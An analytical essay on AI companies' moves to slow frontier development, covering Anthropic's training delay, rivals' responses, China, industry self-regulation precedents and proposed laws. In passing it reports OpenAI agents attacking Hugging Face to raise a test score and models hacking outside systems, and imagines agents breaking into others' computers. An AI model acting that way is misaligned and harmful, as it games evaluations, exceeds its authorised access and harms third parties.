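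Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work.

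These endorsements came from the people who control the budgets, so they should have raised each company's confidence in the others. But Musk's and Hassabis's posts didn't commit their companies to anything, and Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

The companies' later actions were less alike than their leaders' words:

- Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and announced a training delay in November.
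- OpenAI promised evaluators similar access. Altman also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. This could be a real sacrifice, but a company can postpone a share sale without slowing its research.
- Google DeepMind and SpaceX don't appear to have announced a delay comparable to Anthropic's.
- Meta hadn't endorsed the essay, and released two new frontier models in October.

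Companies kept competing on products as before. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the success of Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September, compelled OpenAI to unveil a rival called Dots. OpenAI unveiled it less than three weeks after Altman's endorsement. This shows how quickly OpenAI still responded to a competitor, though it didn't break any promise, because a company can launch products without making its models more capable.

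### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could be longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

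Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that train and run its models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei sees this wait as a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

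The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much difference some of these steps would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives its median results:

| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
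| Wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months later, and about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods on smaller models, so a training run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have produced in November. On these estimates, the delay slows progress by only 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, or about two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

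The 14-day wait does more because it applies to every new frontier model, not just one. It also slows the process in which each model helps build the next. But Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they don't lose the full 14 days.

All these estimates are very uncertain, because they depend on a model of how AI will speed up its own development. They also measure only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop somebody from stealing its most dangerous model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it slows the field by only two days. Moving 100 employees may matter more than either delay, since it changes what they work on as well as how fast the company moves.

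A company in a stag hunt could reasonably take steps like these without waiting for its rivals. Suppose a short delay reduces its chance of winning a prize of 100 by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 2, and the extra safety work cuts the risk of disaster by half a percentage point. The delay is then worthwhile if D is above 400. Slowing down fully would reduce its expected winnings by 40, and the company would still refuse to do that alone unless D were above 2,667.

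Small steps can also build trust. Askell and colleagues argue that when one company shows trust in another, it gives the other a reason to do the same, and that distrust can spread in the same way. If OpenAI or Google responded to Anthropic's delay by delaying too, Anthropic could risk a longer delay. By early December, the two companies had had less than a week to respond.

### Are companies already free to slow down?

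In a post on the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour established companies.

Sacks was right that no law prevents a company from slowing down. But a company that refuses to slow down alone may still sincerely want a joint slowdown. At a D of 1,000, it would prefer that everyone slow down but would still go fast if its rivals did. A company with a D of 100 would also go fast if its rivals did, so an outsider can't tell the two apart by watching whether they slow down alone.

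They should differ in other ways. A company that really wants a joint slowdown should accept inspections and support rules that bind it as tightly as its rivals. It should also take small steps alone when it would lose little by doing so and they make its models safer. A company seeking regulatory capture would prefer rules that it already meets and its competitors don't. Anthropic's steps in November came 11 weeks after Sacks's challenge and partly met it.

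In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that Anthropic should have so much influence over the pace of AI development. He agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown can suit the leader, because it gives competitors less chance to catch up. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere executive still has a stake in how strict the limits are and when they start.

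A leader has much less to gain by slowing down alone, so this suspicion applies less to the training delay. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much commercial damage, and some may have thought it would reassure customers or regulators. The rise in shares makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice and suggests that Anthropic could do more without much commercial harm.

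Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they don't know the original schedule. A second commenter replied that faking such a public promise would be risky, since an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training plans and publish what they found.

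### Meta's refusal

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after the September endorsements. He argued that people won't want AI agents that don't do what they ask, so companies already have "a strong natural incentive" to make them safe. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he gave the example of Meta delaying Muse over safety and security concerns without asking other companies to do the same. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, similarly said that companies should pause if they find that a product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

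This argument works for faults that customers notice. If an assistant buys the wrong things, people will stop using it, and Meta will lose money. The argument works less well for harm to other people. A customer might be happy with an agent that quietly breaks into somebody else's computer to get a task done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to try to get a better score on a test. Customers also can't punish a company after a disaster that puts everyone out of business.

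Zuckerberg may care as much about preventing a catastrophe as Amodei does but think that going fast adds little to the risk. He also said that Meta was using most of its computing power to serve people, not to race towards AI that improves itself. If that is true, the company is choosing a different direction, not a slower pace. But Meta also has a financial reason to keep going. It planned to spend $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as the year before, and needed products that would justify the spending.

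Meta's chief scientist and several of his colleagues had signed *Pacing the Frontier* less than two months earlier. As with LeCun's doubts about language models, their opinions didn't decide the company's position.

A slowdown can still work for a while if the company that refuses to join is behind. In that case, Forlini goes too far in presenting Meta's refusal as a "weakest link" problem, in which a slowdown is only as effective as its least cooperative member. Suppose Meta is six months behind the leaders and keeps its pace while everyone else halves theirs. Meta would take about a year to catch up, because the leaders would do another six months' worth of work in that time. Until then, the slowdown would still delay the most capable models. After that, Meta would be ahead, and the others would have to choose whether to speed up again.

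Meta's progress in October mattered because the closer Meta gets to the leading companies, the less time they can gain by slowing down without it. In Meta's own tests, its new models beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's in some areas, such as coding and memory. An independent tester ranked one of the new models first on cybersecurity tasks.

### China

Chinese companies limit an American slowdown in a similar way. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China. If they slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger the democracies' security. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was calling for a slowdown at the time.

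Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a slowdown that set American companies back six weeks would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic's delay sets progress back by far less than six weeks. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back.

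Lifland of the AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, so a US lead of a few months isn't nearly enough, and the US will probably need an agreement with China. The group wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

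In the two-company example, this would work if China's leaders had a D above 296 and believed that the US would keep the agreement. An American pause would give them evidence that it would. But the US would lose part of its lead while it found out whether China's leaders feared a disaster enough to slow down too.

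## Can better priorities in the industry replace regulation?

If each AI company would slow down only when its rivals did too, a law that binds all of them could help. But laws take time to write, and legislators can write them badly. The alternative is self-regulation, meaning rules that companies or a profession set and enforce themselves without being legally required to.

### The case for self-regulation

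Developers usually know more than officials about what their models can do and how they fail. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that this was one reason Anthropic didn't push for strict safety laws in 2023 and 2024. The company thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic decided to support transparency laws first and use what they revealed to design stricter laws later.

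Companies can also change their own rules quickly. Anthropic could start its 14-day wait before using new models for research as soon as its leaders agreed to it, while Congress can take years to pass a law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that voluntary measures also let companies try different approaches and use the same one in countries with different legal systems.

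Regulation can protect large companies from competition. Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million a year. That is about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's recent annualised revenue, but 10 per cent for a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

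National laws and company policies both have limited reach across borders. A company can apply its own policy in all its offices, including those abroad, but that policy doesn't bind its foreign rivals. A national law can apply to those rivals if they want to sell in the country that passed it.

### Holdouts, secrecy and broken promises

Amodei no longer thinks voluntary measures are enough. He wrote in November 2026 that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If six companies make a promise and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all six keep it is 53 per cent.

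The companies' superior knowledge helps the public only if managers act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some insiders evidently saw a problem in time, but the public learned of it from a newspaper after the damage was done.

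Companies can drop voluntary rules as quickly as they adopt them. Google deleted its pledge not to build AI weapons, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training unilaterally. Someone harmed after a company abandons such a promise usually has no right to enforce it. They may be able to sue for negligence, but that claim depends on the law.

### Regulating themselves to avoid a law

Companies sometimes adopt voluntary rules because they expect legislators to impose stricter ones otherwise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in a journal in 2000) models this using pollution. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort, because people have to learn about the problem and organise, and the companies may lobby against them. Finally, the companies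 compete for customers under whatever rules result.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the threat works. Suppose a campaign would lead to a law requiring 10 units of safety, each of which is worth 1 to the public and costs the companies 1. If companies have already provided some safety voluntarily, the law will demand less extra, but not one unit less for every voluntary unit. Say it demands 0.8 less. With v voluntary units, a campaign then adds 10 − 0.8v. If the campaign costs the public F, people won't bother when

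$$10 - 0.8v \le F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \ge \frac{10 - F}{0.8}$$

| Cost of a campaign (F) | Voluntary safety needed to prevent it | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | Nothing, because nobody would campaign anyway |
| 8 | 2.5 | Provide 2.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | Provide 7.5 |
| 1 | 11.25 | Accept the law, which requires only 10 |

In this example, companies voluntarily do the most for safety when the public could easily get a law passed, but not so easily that companies stop trying to prevent one. If nobody could get a law passed, companies do nothing.

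Both sides can benefit when companies forestall a law. If a campaign for the law would cost the public 4, the companies pay 7.5 instead of 10, and the public gets 7.5 instead of the 6 it would have had left after paying for the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their full model, as long as one side's lobbying doesn't much change how effective the other's is. They also argue that competition law should let companies coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts, because they can forestall a law more often if they act together.

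This is a good argument for self-regulation, but Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies can't reverse their voluntary pollution cuts, for example because they have built cleaner factories. That assumption often fails for AI, because a company can quickly rewrite its safety policy. If it waits until campaigners have disbanded, they have to organise again to oppose the change.

Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release US law didn't limit at the time. Total releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. They used the estimated share of people in each state who belonged to conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases were lower where membership was higher. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution itself makes people join such groups. But a federal law had required factories to report their releases publicly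 since 1987, and they cautiously suggest that this made the threat of regulation more serious. If so, companies cut pollution voluntarily partly because a law had forced them to disclose it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Trade associations tend to write codes of conduct when citizens and governments think an industry is unsafe or can't control itself, according to Jennifer Nash in a volume from the National Academies. The American chemical industry faced this distrust after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

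In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations, but it hadn't expelled anyone.

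King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used public reports on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

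Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the programme did harm is therefore weak, but they found no sign that it made members cleaner.

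Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. The improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have shifted public attention to companies outside it. After an accident, a member could also cite its membership as evidence that it hadn't been negligent.

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in American nuclear power. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credited it with making accidents less likely. Nuclear power had fewer companies than chemicals, and they competed less. The institute could also turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

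Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete intensely, and no American regulator has general authority to shut down a dangerous model. King and Lenox could measure what chemical companies did because the law required those companies to publish figures. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. For AI, researchers have mostly had to compare what companies promised with what they chose to disclose.

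### Have AI companies kept their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

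These scores are better evidence of openness than of compliance. A company might protect its weights very well and publish nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. Even a high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since the company might have tested its models anyway. But this uncertainty is a failure of the scheme, because the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and the public can't tell whether companies kept them.

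The promises made around the Seoul summit in 2024 were easier to check, because companies had to publish a safety framework. Of the 20 companies that had signed by November 2025, eight had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories named in the paper, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. This is a poor result, because publishing a document is among the easiest promises for an AI company to keep.

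Companies often commit to very little in their published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, so the company could comply by considering the step and rejecting it. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

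Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also scored documents rather than behaviour, and a company may do more than it has written down. But they found that a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, by adopting in each area the best practice already used by any of the 12 companies. That gap would probably be smaller if Anthropic's race to the top worked well for written commitments. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

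### What is binding now?

The US has no federal law requiring safety testing of frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

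This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise. It can avoid the risk of a fine by committing only to "consider" stopping, rather than to stop at a clear threshold. The fine is also small. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Developers that don't sign must still obey the law. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size, which gives companies a much stronger reason to comply than California's fine.

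President Trump has mostly opposed binding rules. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. He later signed an executive order that Amodei described as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory.

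### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

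The signatories and officials disagreed about what should follow. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The Accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

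The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding a call for outside checks. But Responsible Care also had a signed code and the support of senior executives. The Accord is more likely to work if evaluators can publish their findings and companies that fail an audit face consequences.

The threat of a law has grown since the companies signed. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, told Stanton that some Republicans might cooperate. But Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia, expected Trump to veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

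If Maxwell and colleagues' theory is right, this should produce more voluntary safety measures, because companies face a possible law that they still have a chance of preventing. Anthropic announced its training delay in late November, which fits the theory. But the delay also fits Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and he was publicly asking for legislation at the time. Companies that hope to avoid a law entirely would be a better test of the theory.

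### How law can make employees' values count

Law can also support people inside companies who want to be careful. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law, they can tell California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the employee every month on their response.

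Suppose an engineer has $5 million in unvested shares and thinks reporting a danger would carry a 20 per cent chance of losing them. Legal protection that reduces the chance to 5 per cent would cut the expected loss from $1 million to $250,000. The engineer still has to care enough to accept that risk, so the law depends on employees' values too. The law also specifies where to report dangers, which might have helped the scientist who knew about He Jiankui's plans to edit embryos but didn't know whom to tell.

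SB 53's protection is narrower than the protection proposed in the 2024 right-to-warn letter. It doesn't cover employees who take confidential information to journalists, or engineers outside the safety-related jobs it lists. It also doesn't name independent evaluators among the people an employee may tell. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had been in contact with outside organisations, so the law might not have helped them even if their account is correct.

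Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could fill part of this gap. If a company denies what an employee says, an evaluator can look at the evidence. Evaluators also give employees an approved person to talk to. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs such "informed outsiders" because it is legally and practically difficult for a trade association to punish its own members.

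Evaluators will be less useful if companies can choose lenient ones. Anthropic's proposed framework for federal law, published in June 2026, would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer. It would also use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would protect whistleblowers and penalize false statements.

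### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's draft bill

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law on frontier AI:

1. Companies should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and should disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, should test the models. The government should be able to block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
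3. Every frontier company should give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit should prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
5. The law should moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic's voluntary versions of some of these steps could help legislators see what is practical. A law would then remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being careful, since American rivals would have to take the same steps. Amodei would combine the law with strict export controls on chips so that China couldn't easily catch up.

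Lifland supports the first three principles. He expects many disputes over whether a model is too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. But he thinks it is better for the government to decide than to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He would rather slow the field by capping the computing power companies use for AI research than by blocking models that lack adequate safeguards.

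Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than these principles. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that Anthropic's bill might make it legally harder to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that other safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

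A company can use a weak law, as well as a voluntary promise, to forestall a strict law. The draft bill may therefore be better evidence of what Anthropic would accept than an essay is. But it was a discussion draft, and six weeks later Amodei publicly endorsed letting the government block even internal training. The revised bill should show how much of that power Anthropic will support in legal language.

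The incident also shows how outsiders can influence a company that wants to be seen as responsible. Anthropic had to respond to critics whose opinion mattered to its reputation. Those critics could only influence the company because somebody leaked the draft.

### Who should decide?

Even if AI companies' staff had excellent values and could enforce them across the whole industry, they would still be a small, unrepresentative group making decisions for everyone else. Critics said the same of the biologists at Asilomar.

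This objection becomes stronger as self-regulation becomes more effective. When one engineer refuses to work on autonomous weapons, others remain free to build them, and few people would say the engineer needs the public's permission. But if every capable company refused, their employees would in effect have set national defence policy, and people who disagreed couldn't vote them out.

In *What Do We Want From AI?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), John P. Nelson argues that AI policy should start from "public values", goals that almost everyone in a society shares even if they disagree about how to achieve them. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and found that over 90 per cent supported principles such as free speech, gender equality and physical safety. More than 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care.

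But these values often conflict. A system that scans private messages for planned attacks might improve safety and reduce privacy, and a survey showing that people want both isn't enough to decide whether to build it. Nelson thinks citizens have to settle such questions through politics and deliberation, because experts can't work out in advance what goals people will have. He wants American states to experiment with different rules and accepts that some of those rules will fail.

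Governments and voters can choose badly too. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its terms, and a government with the power to block models might use that power against companies it dislikes. Amodei warns that a government could use AI to watch its citizens in great detail, or command an army of drones that obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. In such cases the public may be safer if some engineers refuse to help the government.

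A good law can limit this danger by restricting the government as well as the companies. Amodei would let the government block a model only for specified risks, such as biological weapons, and with protection against political favouritism. Courts can also intervene, although Anthropic's lawsuits have so far had mixed results. Voters can eventually replace a government that abuses its power. But people in other countries will also live with the consequences of American AI, and they have no say in American elections.

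Acemoglu and Johnson, in *It’s time to rechart the course of technology* (2023), want the public to have more say over technology without asking officials to design it. They write that the choice between automating work and helping workers "must not be the sole decision of a handful of entrepreneurs and engineers". They think change can begin only with a new narrative about what technology is for. That narrative might persuade some managers that cutting wages isn't their main job, and influence tens of thousands of young people who want to work in technology.

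Acemoglu and Johnson don't expect it to have much effect on the industry's tycoons, so they also want specific policies. Governments would use regulation and incentives to make worker-friendly technology profitable to develop, while companies would decide what to invent. Large investors could help by demanding to know whether a company's products will automate jobs or create new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson compare this approach to that of the American Progressives, who won reforms more than a century ago by turning public anger at big business into laws.
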